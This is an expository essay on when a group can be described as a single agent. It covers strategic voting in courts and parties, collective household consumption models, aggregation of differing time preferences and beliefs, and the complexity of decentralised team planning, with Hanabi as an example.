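The company's acceptance of the pay sacrifice is a corporate attitude, meaning one that we ascribe to the group as an agent and that no member needs to share. A common attitude, by contrast, is one that everybody holds, that everybody believes everybody holds, and so on. A group can have either kind of attitude without the other.

Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, discusses people who act together without forming a company or a court. Roelofs wants to explain such actions by joint beliefs and desires. On this account, people jointly want something only if all or most of them individually want it and they are disposed to act together to get it. By contrast, when we say that the people in a park expected rain and wanted to stay dry, so they ran under the gazebo, we may mean only that each of them did. Describing the crowd as one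 agent then adds nothing, as with bakery managers who each cut prices when it rains.

The second condition can fail in several ways. Five friends may all want to go to a bar but stay at home because none knows the others want to go. Two people who want to meet may fail to because they can't communicate and don't know which place to choose. Or everybody may want a result but hope somebody else will do the work. Without these obstacles, "the friends want to go out" is a good basis for predicting what they will do together. Roelofs calls such groups quasi-agential because they resemble agents in some respects without fully being agents.

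This kind of description is very short because the group's desire is the same as each member's, but it only works when the members agree. A group can hold a corporate attitude even when its members disagree, because it has a procedure for reaching one. To predict that attitude, an observer has to know the procedure.

### Members who misreport what they believe

A premise-based procedure can give members a reason to lie. If all three judges in the contract case answer honestly, the court will find the defendant liable, which Judge 1 thinks is wrong. Judge 1 can prevent this by denying that there was a contract. The court will then hold that there was none, although two of its three judges believe there was.

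Moen argues that such behaviour rules out group agency by a test that List and Pettit themselves accept. They follow Dennett in treating something as an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well. We expect an agent to believe what the evidence clearly supports. But in Moen's main example, a political party denies that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming, although all three of its members believe that they do. Two of them oppose policies to cut emissions, and they deny the science to make the party less likely to support such policies. Anyone who treats the party as a rational agent will wrongly predict that it accepts the science, while someone who knows what the members want can predict the denial. Moen calls this second approach the physical stance, although it involves taking the intentional stance towards each member.

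The party is a weaker example than the court, where Judge 1's lie changes the verdict. The two opponents also reject the premise that the party should support the policies if emissions cause warming, so they would win an honest vote. Lying would help them only if somebody else changed their mind or lied.

List and Pettit also discuss strategic voting, including a case in which members all deny something they believe because each expects the others to deny it and wants to conform. They reply that groups should be organised so that members have an incentive to be honest. A judge who cares about getting each premise right, and not about who wins the case, has no reason to lie under a premise-based procedure. List and Pettit suggest that people may come to care about the right things in a society where they earn esteem for thinking as members of the group. Moen objects that this relies on idealised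 members, whereas List and Pettit say their theory should work for "real people, who behave strategically when this is expedient".

Pettit also has a more general reply, from work with Frank Jackson. They argue that explanations at different levels give complementary information, so we can explain a decision by both the party's aims and its members' aims. Moen doesn't dispute this in general, but thinks the group-level explanation often adds nothing useful when members vote strategically.

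That conclusion seems too strong. Moen also describes a person, Linda, who dismisses the evidence for global warming because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does now. The party's behaviour looks much the same, and "it denies whatever would commit it to costly policies" might predict the party as well as it predicts Linda. Moen replies that Linda contains no smaller agents with strategies of their own. The denial does come about differently in the two cases, but that doesn't show that treating the party as one biased agent makes our predictions worse. We would need to know how often the single-agent description fails in real groups, and Moen's examples are hypothetical.

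In *Collectives as Theoretical Entities*, Botting raises a different objection, that groups have no intentional properties of their own. Every property of a group reduces to the properties of its members, perhaps in a complex way, whereas no part of an individual has beliefs or goals. The pay sacrifice that nobody wanted doesn't refute this, because the members' votes on the premises still determine the company's decision. But even if everything about a group depends on its members, a description of the group can be short and useful, just as a description of a fluid can be without mentioning its atoms.

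### Courts that publish every opinion

Some real courts let both their verdict and their reasons stand when the two conflict. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, point out that courts such as the Supreme Court of Canada publish the judges' separate opinions. The vote on the outcome decides what happens to the parties, while majority views on the legal questions guide later cases. Rich and Knowlton therefore think the dilemma is less of a threat to courts than to other groups, although they concede that the court's beliefs may still be inconsistent.

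This makes the single-agent description longer, and sometimes it isn't enough. In one hypothetical case, nine judges decide whether a law entitles a hospital in a populous area to more money. Four say it entitles hospitals in such areas, two say it entitles all hospitals, and three say it entitles none. The hospital wins six to three, but no interpretation has a majority. In the United States, the usual approach is to look for the narrowest ground shared by the winning judges, which here is that hospitals in populous areas are entitled to more. To work this out, a lawyer has to go back to the separate opinions.

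The US Supreme Court decided a real case of this kind, involving the company Tidewater Transfer, in 1949. Five of the nine judges upheld a law that let residents of Washington, DC, sue citizens of the states in federal court. Three of the five relied on one constitutional argument and two on another, but a majority of the court rejected each argument. Washington residents can still bring such suits, although no majority of the court agreed on why the law was constitutional.

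*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, a recent working paper, uses 14 Supreme Court cases with this structure to test whether later judges treat the court as a rational agent. Judges who do should give the leading opinion's premises as much weight as the conclusion that follows from them, even though only a minority of the court accepted those premises. A language model classified later references to each as positive, negative or neutral. The conclusion, which a majority backed, had the better balance of positive to negative references in nine cases, the premises did in three, and two cases were tied.

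The paper concludes that later judges discount whatever lacked a majority, which favours the member-level account. This is some evidence against List and Pettit, but the sample is small and the typical difference was slight. The conclusion of a case did better than both competing premises only half the time. The test also concerns how judges treat past decisions, so it doesn't show which description would better predict the court's next decision.

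### More judges and more questions

Suppose a court uses a premise-based procedure with two independent premises. Each judge's views take two bits to record, and so do the court's. The last column of the table shows how often the majority's judgements would conflict if the judges also voted on the conclusion, assuming each judge decided each premise by tossing a coin.

| Judges | All the judges' views | The court's views | Conflicting majorities |
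|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 bits | 2 bits | 9% |
| 9 | 18 bits | 2 bits | 20% |
| 101 | 202 bits | 2 bits | 25% |

The court's views take two bits to describe however many judges there are, and the translation doesn't grow either. Without the premise-based procedure, conflicts become more common in larger courts. Each premise wins a majority half of the time, so both premises win majorities a quarter of the time, but in a large court it is very unlikely that most judges will individually accept both premises.

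Real judges don't vote at random, and their majorities seem to conflict much less often. In a 2014 thesis, Matthew Hitt found 146 dilemmas among the thousands of cases the US Supreme Court decided from 1946 to 2010. The true number may well be higher, since a later search found cases that Hitt's method had missed. But even if it were several times higher, the statement "the court's reasons support its verdicts" would have few exceptions.

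Each added premise lengthens the description of the court by one bit and the description of its members by one bit per judge. But a consistent agent's views on the premises settle every claim built from them with "and", "or" and "not". Five independent premises produce more than four billion claims that differ in meaning, and five bits settle them all. The court's existing views don't settle a new independent premise, though. To predict the court's view on it, we have to assume that the court will follow the evidence, and Moen's strategic voters make this assumption less reliable.

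### Responsibility, consciousness and moral status

Even if describing a group as one agent is the best way to predict it, we may not know whom to blame for what it does. Suppose the employees' company goes ahead with the pay sacrifice and a family can't pay its rent. No employee supported the sacrifice, so blaming them individually may seem incomplete, and some philosophers conclude that we should hold the group itself responsible. But this can give people an easy way to avoid blame. When the chip maker National Semiconductor failed to test chips it had sold to the US Defense Department, the company accepted full responsibility and denied that any of its employees were at fault. Blame is also partly separate from prediction. Moen, who thinks group agency is redundant for prediction, allows that we may be right to hold some groups responsible.

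Whether a group agent has experiences is a further question. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists think that consciousness depends on how physical things are organised. The United States takes in information, monitors itself and responds flexibly to its surroundings. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists have no good reason to exclude it just because its parts are people spread over a continent. In *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), he contrasts this claim with a milder one of Pettit's, which is meant to be less "challenging and mysterious".

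List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tentatively rejects Schwitzgebel's conclusion. List's argument relies on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to the information a system has as a whole, beyond what its parts have separately. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, although their experiences would probably be very different from ours.

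We can't settle this dispute by predicting what groups do, because a court with experiences and a court without them could give the same verdicts. The dispute still matters for how we should treat groups, and List draws a conclusion about their normative status. If only beings with experiences have interests that matter for their own sake, and a company has no experiences, then its bankruptcy is bad only for people such as its owners, staff and customers.

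## A couple treated as one consumer and one investor

Couples argue, trade favours and take turns when deciding what to buy, but an outsider sees only what they buy. Economists have usually described a household as one consumer with one set of goals and one budget, which they call the unitary model. In the collective model, each partner has separate goals, and the only assumption is that the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other affordable purchases would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. The two models make different predictions about spending, so we can use spending data to choose between them.

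### How one consumer responds to prices

Suppose the price of coffee rises by a penny, and a consumer receives just enough extra money to be as well off as before. The resulting change in how much tea the consumer buys is called a compensated response. A square table of the compensated responses of every good to every price is called the Slutsky matrix. Its entry for good *i* and price *j* is

*s*ᵢⱼ = ∂*q*ᵢ/∂*p*ⱼ + *q*ⱼ ∂*q*ᵢ/∂*m*,

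where *q* is a quantity, *p* is a price and *m* is the total budget. The first term is the response without compensation, and the second is the effect of the extra money.

For one consumer, this table is symmetric, meaning that the quantity of tea responds to the price of coffee exactly as the quantity of coffee responds to the price of tea. Let *e* be the least money the consumer needs to stay equally well off. If coffee costs a penny more, *e* rises by a penny for each unit of coffee bought, so the quantity of coffee is the slope of *e* with respect to the price of coffee, and likewise for tea. Each compensated response is therefore the slope of a slope, ∂²*e*/∂*p*ᵢ∂*p*ⱼ, which is the same whichever price is varied first.

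Symmetry makes the description shorter. A table for eight goods has 64 entries, but one consumer's table is symmetric, so only 36 of them are free: the eight on the diagonal and one for each of the 28 pairs of goods.

### Two people behind one shopping basket

Let's call the partners Nadia and Tom. An efficient couple chooses as if it were maximising

μ × (Nadia's utility) + (1 − μ) × (Tom's utility),

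where μ measures how much Nadia's wishes count. If μ never changed, this sum would be the goal of a single consumer, and the couple's table would be symmetric. But μ may depend on prices. Suppose Nadia drives to work, so dearer petrol reduces what she brings home and gives Tom more say, and Tom likes beer. Dearer petrol then makes the couple buy more beer. Dearer beer has no matching effect on petrol, because it doesn't change what either of them earns.

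Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what an efficient couple's table must look like:

*s*ᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ.

The first part, σ, is symmetric. In the second part, *b*ⱼ is how much a compensated rise in price *j* shifts μ, and *a*ᵢ is how much a shift in μ changes purchases of good *i*. Every column of the second part is a multiple of *a*, so it has rank one. A third member adds a second weight, which can raise the rank to two, and each further member can raise it by at most one.

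A rank-one table for eight goods has 8 + 8 − 1 = 15 free numbers. Two of these add nothing that the symmetric part's 36 free numbers don't already cover, so a couple's table has 36 + 13 = 49 free entries. The same method gives the numbers for larger households. The last column takes into account two rules that every household obeys: its spending adds up to its budget, and it buys the same things if all prices and its income double.

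| Members | Free entries for 8 goods | With the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 49 | 39 |
| 3 | 58 | 46 |
| 4 | 63 | 49 |
| 5 or more | 64 | 49 |

With eight goods, the two rules leave 49 free entries, so this test can't distinguish a household of four from one that follows no further rule. With only four goods, it can't distinguish even a couple from such a household. Some inequalities still restrict the table as long as the household has fewer members than goods.

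Describing Nadia and Tom as two separate consumers takes 72 entries, plus a rule for how they divide their money. The couple's table is shorter, but it predicts only their combined purchases, not who gets what.

### What the spending data show

Browning and Chiappori applied their test to Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people who lived alone, which suggests that the problem was treating two people as one, not the theory of the consumer. They did not reject the weaker pattern predicted for efficient couples.

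Couples also failed a simpler test of whether they act as one consumer. If they did, their purchases would depend on their total income, regardless of who earned it. In *Income and Outcomes*, Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) studied Canadian couples without children and found that spending on each partner depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes and ages. Their method assumes that couples are efficient, so the results can't be evidence of efficiency.

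Another test of efficiency uses relative income and relative age, provided that they affect purchases only through μ. Suppose a change in relative income makes a couple spend £10 more on Nadia's clothes and £6 less on Tom's. If a change in relative age raises spending on her clothes by £5, it must lower spending on his by £3. The ratio of the income effect to the age effect must be the same for every good, because both changes act through μ.

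Data from other countries often show the same pattern. In *Collective Households and “Unitary” Households, and the Role of Outside Options*, Kapan tested two-earner couples from a 1994 Turkish survey and rejected the unitary model but not the collective model. In British data on couples living with one child over 16, the collective model fails with one or two decision makers but not with three, so the child seems to have a say too.

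The support for the collective model is weaker than these results suggest. The model allows more patterns than the unitary model, so it is harder to reject, and a test on noisy data may fail to reject it even if it is false. *Is consumption efficiency within households falsifiable?* (2017) reports that researchers have seldom, if ever, rejected the model, and argues that the standard way of testing it can mislead. Farming data from Burkina Faso count against efficiency. Households there use noticeably fewer inputs on a plot when a woman farms it than when a man does, other things equal. They could probably harvest more by moving some inputs to the women's plots.

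A survey usually observes each household only once, so researchers testing symmetry have to infer how a household would respond to other prices from what other households buy. *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry* (2025) proves that such data are always compatible with a symmetric average table. A researcher who rejects symmetry using such data must therefore be relying on a further assumption, such as a formula for demand or limits on how strongly purchases respond to income.

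Describing a couple would be easier if we could learn Nadia's and Tom's tastes from similar people who live alone. This works only if people keep their tastes when they move in together, an assumption that Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, calls controversial. Hubner shows how to test it without knowing who consumes what in a couple and without following people as they marry or separate. If tastes are stable, the choices of couples and singles must be consistent with each other when we imagine these people paired up differently.

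### From one household to a whole economy

Many economic models go further and describe all the households in a country as one representative consumer. In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when such a description is exact for every distribution of income. At given prices, everyone must spend an extra pound in the same way. If poor households spend 40p of an extra pound on food and rich ones spend 10p, moving £100 from a rich household to a poor one raises spending on food by £30, even though prices and total income stay the same. A single consumer with that total income would have no reason to buy more food.

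Gorman's condition also covers a special case of the couple. If Nadia and Tom each buy things only for themselves and would spend an extra pound in the same way, their total purchases don't depend on who has more say. The couple can then be treated as one consumer even if μ changes every day.

Without such a condition, almost nothing that is true of individual consumers has to be true of the total. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved this for excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they own. Except when some price is close to zero, the total excess demand of perfectly rational consumers can follow any continuous pattern that obeys the two rules above, as long as there are at least as many consumers as goods. As with McGarvey's theorem about majority votes, knowing that the members are consistent does little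 to shorten the description of the group.

In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), the economist Alan Kirman concluded that a representative consumer may respond to a new policy differently from the people it stands for, even if it fits past data exactly. It may also prefer one situation to another when all of them prefer the opposite. Someone who uses it to choose policies could then make everyone worse off while counting the change as an improvement.

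Like McGarvey's theorem, these theorems show what could happen, but real people's incomes and tastes aren't arbitrary. A representative consumer may still predict total spending well while the distribution of incomes stays roughly the same. But tax reforms change that distribution, and economists often want to use the model to study them.

### A patient partner and an impatient one

Couples also decide how much to save. Suppose Nadia values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit now, and Tom values it at 0.5. These numbers are their yearly discount factors. They share whatever they buy, enjoy it equally, and choose by averaging their valuations.

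| Years from now | Nadia | Tom | Average | Average as a share of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

Each partner's discount factor is the same every year, but the couple's rises towards Nadia's 0.9, because Tom hardly cares about the distant future and has little influence on choices about it. The couple therefore looks impatient only about the near future. Offered 100 units of benefit now or 135 in a year, it takes the 100, since 135 × 0.70 is 94.5. If both offers are delayed by a year, it prefers to wait for the 135, which it values at 71.6 today, compared with 70 for the 100.

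In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that any weighted average of people with different discount factors has this present bias. An observer who treats the couple as one person may attribute the bias to weak willpower, although neither partner has trouble sticking to a plan. Different discount factors may well be common in real couples. Jackson and Yariv cite a Canadian estimate that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he can, which gives her more reason to save.

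The couple could try to avoid the problem by always using a factor of 0.7. But suppose it can gain 47 units of benefit now, give up 140 next year and gain 100 the year after:

- Nadia's total is 47 − 126 + 81 = 2.
- Tom's total is 47 − 70 + 25 = 2.
- With a factor of 0.7, the total is 47 − 98 + 49 = −2.

Both partners want to accept, but the agent that is supposed to represent them refuses. Jackson and Yariv use offers of this kind to prove a general result. If people differ in patience, any smooth rule that respects their unanimous wishes and gives the group one constant discount factor must use the discount factor of one of them. If no two of them are equally patient, the person whose discount factor it uses is a dictator. Majority voting doesn't help, because a majority can prefer spending plan A to B, B to C, and C to A.

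The same bias appears when people choose on behalf of others. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv report experiments in which subjects acted as "social planners" for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. But nobody had to wait; in the 2011 version, tokens of three colours stood for three dates, and each member's discount factor set the tokens' cash value. The experiments therefore measure how people balance other people's interests, not how well couples keep to their savings plans.

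Whether Nadia and Tom reverse their decision depends on how they choose next year. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* recommends describing a decision maker by a sequence of utility functions rather than one. If the partners return to equal weights every January, they will overturn last year's plan. To carry it out, they have to let Nadia's weight grow from 50 to 50 at the start to a ratio of 0.9 to 0.5 after one year, or about 64 to 36, and to about 76 to 24 after two. With these weights, the couple is one agent that keeps to its plan, but Tom has to accept less say each year.

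### Partners who disagree about the weather

Weights also have to shift when partners hold different beliefs. Suppose Nadia and Tom expect a bonus next Saturday, which they can split or give entirely to one of them. Each values half the bonus at 20 and the whole of it at 30. Nadia thinks the probability of rain that day is 0.9, and Tom thinks it is 0.3. Rain doesn't affect the bonus, but they can bet the bonus on the weather. If Nadia gets everything when it rains and Tom gets everything when it is dry, Nadia expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and Tom expects 0.7 × 30 = 21. Both prefer this to the 20 each would get from splitting.

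An agent with fixed weights can't carry out this agreement, because it gives Nadia the whole bonus only if her weight is above two thirds, and then it does so whatever the weather. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove the same point with two people who disagree about the colour of a cake. They also rule out the possibility that an agent indifferent between two options could use the colour to break the tie.

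Each partner's weight should instead be multiplied by the probability that the partner gave to what happened. If Nadia and Tom start as equals and it rains, their weights become

0.5 × 0.9 : 0.5 × 0.3 = 75 : 25.

If it stays dry, they become 12.5 to 87.5. In both cases the larger weight is above two thirds, so the winner of the bet takes the bonus. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived this rule for two players who build a machine to act for them. It applies equally to a company or a contract. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is efficient if and only if, for some starting weights, it always maximises

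*w*₁P₁(observations) × E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂P₂(observations) × E₂[*U*₂].

Here P₁ and E₁ are probabilities and expectations under the first person's beliefs, and *U*₁ is that person's utility. If both people have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and the weights never change. This special case is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) explain the rule by constructing a single rational agent. The agent knows that someone has tossed a coin, but not how it landed. If it landed heads, Nadia is right about how the world works and only her benefit counts, and if it landed tails, the same is true of Tom. The agent treats rain as evidence for heads and raises the probability of heads from 50% to 75%. That probability is Nadia's weight, so an efficient couple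 acts exactly like this one agent.

Adding one number for each extra member therefore fixes the single-agent description, but doesn't make it short, because it still has to include everything that Nadia and Tom each believe and want. This adds little if the partners disagree only about the rain, but if they disagree about most things, the single-agent description is about as long as descriptions of both partners.

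The theorem also assumes that the partners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. But Nadia might become less sure of rain when she hears that Tom expects a dry day. And once it has rained, Tom would rather split the bonus. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if people honour them after losing the bet.

### One fixed belief and one fixed goal

We usually expect an agent to have one set of probabilities and one set of values, and we expect those values not to depend on facts such as the weather. The economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that a group generally can't meet this standard and also respect its members' unanimous preferences. He restates the result in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. If the members differ enough in both beliefs and values, the group can satisfy the weaker versions of the unanimity condition only by making one member a dictator. The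 strongest version requires the group to prefer an option if some members prefer it and nobody objects, and the group can't satisfy it unless the members share either their beliefs or their values.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) illustrates the difficulty with two gentlemen who may fight a duel. Each is 85% sure that he would win. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, so he expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from the duel. The second values winning at 1 and losing at 0, so he expects 0.85. Not fighting is worth 0 to both, so both want to fight. Averaging their beliefs gives each man an even chance of winning. Averaging their values gives 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. An agent with these averages expects −0.75 from the duel, so it prefers that they not fight.

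That agent may well be wiser than its members. They agree to fight only because each expects to win, and they can't both be right. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Dietrich therefore requires the group to respect unanimous preferences only when its members have the same beliefs. The group must also update its beliefs by Bayes' rule when all its members learn something. Dietrich proves that, with at least three possible states of the world and some technical conditions, only one family of rules meets both requirements. These rules take a weighted arithmetic average of the members' values and a weighted geometric average of their beliefs, rescaled so the probabilities add up to one.

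The duel also shows why arithmetic averages of beliefs don't work. Each man's estimate depends partly on whether the second has a superior weapon. Suppose they learn that he doesn't. If the group updates its arithmetic average, the duel is worth about 0.08, and the group should fight. If the two men update first and the group then averages their new beliefs, the duel is worth −0.19, and the group shouldn't fight. With geometric averages, both methods give about 0.01.

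Mongin considers another solution, letting the value of an outcome depend on the state of the world. This removes the conflict but makes the group's beliefs indeterminate. In Nadia and Tom's agreement, for example, we can say that the couple gives rain a probability of 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, and cares three times as much about Nadia as about Tom if it rains. But we could also call the probability 0.3 and multiply the value of everything that happens in the rain by 3.5. Rain would still count one and a half times as much as dry weather (0.3 × 3.5 to 0.7, instead of 0.6 to 0.4), so the couple's choices would be the same. We can still predict what the couple will do, but "the couple thinks rain is likely" no longer has a definite meaning.

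Other economists have looked for a compromise. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the impossibility also holds for a wider class of preferences, which let a group treat its members' beliefs more flexibly. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) weakens the unanimity condition. In one version, the group must respect a unanimous preference only when its members have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake, and it can hold a range of beliefs instead of a single probability.

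### Larger families

The description we choose determines how many more numbers we need as a family grows. To predict how an efficient family of *k* people saves, we need *k* discount factors and *k* − 1 weights. That is 3 numbers for a couple, 9 for a family of five and 1,999 for a village of a thousand. We need just as many for beliefs about a single event, such as rain. Dietrich's group agent needs only one probability of rain, whatever the size of the family, but we can't use it to predict the bets that the members would all like to make.

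A large group can have a short description if its members differ in a regular way. Jackson and Yariv consider a society whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone counts equally, the society values a benefit *t* years from now at

1/(1 + *t*)

of the same benefit today. It gives next year half the weight of this year, and the year after that a third. The formula contains no number for any particular person, and it works about as well for a million people as for a thousand.

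## A team whose members each see something the others do not

Two rescuers know that someone is trapped behind either the left or the right door. Each hears a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, and they must choose a door at the same moment. They receive 10 points if both choose the correct door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and a penalty if they choose different doors. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses this example to isolate the difficulty created by private information. Unlike Nadia and Tom, the rescuers want the same thing and agree on the odds.

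Someone who heard both signals and directed both rescuers would average 6 points. If each rescuer follows their own signal, they are both right 64% of the time, both wrong 4% and split up 32%. With a penalty of 2 points for splitting up, they average 5.36. With a penalty of 20, they average −0.4. Their best plan is then to agree beforehand to take the left door whatever they hear, which averages 0, though an observer might think that they don't believe their own evidence.

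Researchers call this kind of problem a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It specifies the states of the world, each member's available actions, and how likely each next state is given the current state and everyone's actions. It also specifies what each member is likely to observe, a payoff that all members share, and a number of steps. The members can agree on a plan in advance, but each must then act only on its own observations. With one member, the problem becomes a POMDP, the standard model of a single agent with incomplete information.

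### A coordinator who hands out rules

A single agent can summarise everything it has seen as a probability for each state of the world. A rescuer also has to predict what the other rescuer will do. That depends on what the other has heard and what the other expects the first to do, so each rescuer seems to need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, avoid this regress by imagining a coordinator who sees only what is common knowledge. Because the coordinator can't see private signals, it gives each member a rule from private observations to actions, such as "enter the door your signal points to", and the members apply their rules mechanically. When something becomes public, the coordinator updates a single set of probabilities over the state of the world and what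 each member privately knows.

This conversion is exact. Given what is commonly known, any plan the members could follow amounts to one rule per member, and the coordinator can hand out those rules. Conversely, the members can carry out any of the coordinator's plans without an actual coordinator, because each can work out which rules the coordinator would hand out. If every chance event turns out the same way in both versions, the members observe the same things at the first step, so they act the same way and the world moves to the same next state. The same is true at every later step, so the payoffs are equal. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP, provided that common knowledge is never lost.

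We can describe any such team as one agent. Its belief is the coordinator's set of probabilities, its action is a list of rules, and its goal is the shared payoff.

### What the single agent saves

Suppose each of two members receives one of 10 private signals and chooses one of 5 actions. A rule assigns an action to every signal, so each member has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible rules, and the coordinator chooses among about 9.5 × 10¹³ pairs. Naming a pair takes 46 bits, the same as naming the two members' rules separately at 23 bits each. We can always construct the single agent, but if the rules are arbitrary, describing what it does means listing its members' rules.

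The description "it maximises the team's payoff given what is commonly known" is far shorter than the rules it is meant to replace, provided that the payoff is simple. An arbitrary payoff needs a table with an entry for every combination of signals and actions. The table has 2,500 entries for two members and 125,000 for three, which makes it much longer than the rules.

Even with a simple payoff, prediction can take an enormous amount of computation. A computer that checked a billion combinations of rules a second would need 26 hours for two members and almost 30,000 years for three. We can shorten the search by fixing the first member's rule and then finding the second member's best reply one signal at a time. That leaves only 9.8 million rules to try for two members, but 9.5 × 10¹³ pairs for three, so the shortcut lets us handle one extra member.

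### The cost of planning ahead

When the members act more than once, their rules get longer because each rule has to cover every sequence of signals. Over three steps, a member can face 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sequences, so the rule takes 2,577 bits.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) used two classes of problem to work out how hard it is to find the best plan, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. A computer can solve any problem in PSPACE with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem statement. For a problem in NEXP, it can check a proposed solution in exponential time but may need longer to find one. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. If the number of steps is limited and smaller than the number of states, finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete for one agent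 and NEXP-complete for any team of two or more.

Their proof uses a puzzle about covering a large square grid with tiles, where only some types of tile may lie next to each other. Each of the two members sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. If the squares are the same, the tiles must be the same, and if the squares are adjacent, the tiles must be allowed next to each other. The team can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both members answer from the same correct tiling of the whole grid. A grid 1,024 squares wide takes 11 bits to specify, but the members have to agree on tiles for all 1,048,576 squares. An agent who saw both squares would only have to name two tiles that fit together.

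The result proves that no method can solve every team problem in polynomial time. Researchers believe the same is true of single-agent problems but haven't proved it. Garrido-Merchán notes that the result also means no efficient method can convert every team problem into a single-agent problem of modest size, unless PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are all the same. The coordinator's version is exact, but it can be exponentially larger than the original.

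These results cover the worst case, so a particular team may be easy to predict. They also concern finding the best plan. If we already know the plan, we can look up what the members will do. But a team that faces one of the hard cases probably can't find its best plan any more easily than its observers can. In that case, "it maximises its payoff" is false, and using it to predict the team also takes a lot of computation.

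### What makes the problem smaller

Communication helps most when it carries no penalty. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that the planning problem is then PSPACE-complete, as it is for one agent. In the example with 10 signals, the coordinator hears both signals and names two actions. The full plan now takes 464 bits instead of 46, because it has to cover 100 pairs of signals. But it is much easier to find, because each pair of signals poses a separate choice among 25 pairs of actions, which makes 2,500 options to check. Working out what the team will do from "it maximises its payoff" therefore takes far less computation.

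If each message lowers a team's reward, the team also has to work out when a message is worth sending. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) studied several special classes of team problem, some solvable in polynomial time, and found that adding communication didn't change the worst-case complexity of any of them.

Members can also share their signals after a delay. Nayyar and colleagues show that a member's rule then needs to cover only the still-private signals and the coordinator's current probabilities. For 10 signals and 5 actions, one member's rule in a given public situation has the following length.

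| Each signal stays private for | Cases to cover | Length of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all | 1 | 2 bits |
| 1 step | 10 | 23 bits |
| 2 steps | 100 | 232 bits |
| 3 steps | 1,000 | 2,322 bits |

Even a short delay in sharing information can therefore add a lot of computation. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier method for teams that share what they know every *K* steps. The number of states to consider in this method grows doubly exponentially with *K*.

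The number of possible signals matters for the same reason. The two rescuers each have two signals and two actions, which gives four possible rules per person and 16 pairs of rules, few enough to check by hand. Garrido-Merchán calculates that three members with eight signals and four actions each have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations of rules.

If the members are interchangeable, we can look for one rule that they all follow, which takes 23 bits regardless of the team's size. But having to share a rule can make the team worse off. For example, if the rescuers had to search both rooms, two people who followed the same rule and heard the same signal would always end up in the same room.

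### Hanabi and the public belief

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five piles, one in each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. They score a point for each card in the piles, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or number in another player's hand. The game ends if the players make three wrong plays.

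With two players, there are 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of starting hands. A rule for the first move has to give an action for each of the about nine million hands the other player might hold. A table of these choices, with 20 possible actions, would take almost 40 million bits. But private information doesn't accumulate during the game, because players see their old cards when they play or discard them. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) gives this as one reason some team problems stay manageable.

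*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) applies the coordinator's view to this game. Its program uses a neural network instead of a list of rules. The network takes the public information and a possible hand, and gives an action for that hand. Both players run the same network with the same random numbers, so they arrive at the same rule without talking. The program also keeps separate probabilities for each card, because a full table of joint hands would be too large.

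After each move, both players can rule out every hand for which the rule would have produced a different move. This lets a hint convey more than its literal meaning. In the trained program, a hint about red or yellow cards usually meant that the other player's newest card was playable, and that player played it next more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information the players gained came from conventions like this one.

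In two-player games, the program averaged 24.17 points and got a perfect score 59% of the time. The best hand-written program averaged 23.37. But a similar network without the coordinator's Bayesian updating reached 23.92, so the updating added only about a quarter of a point.

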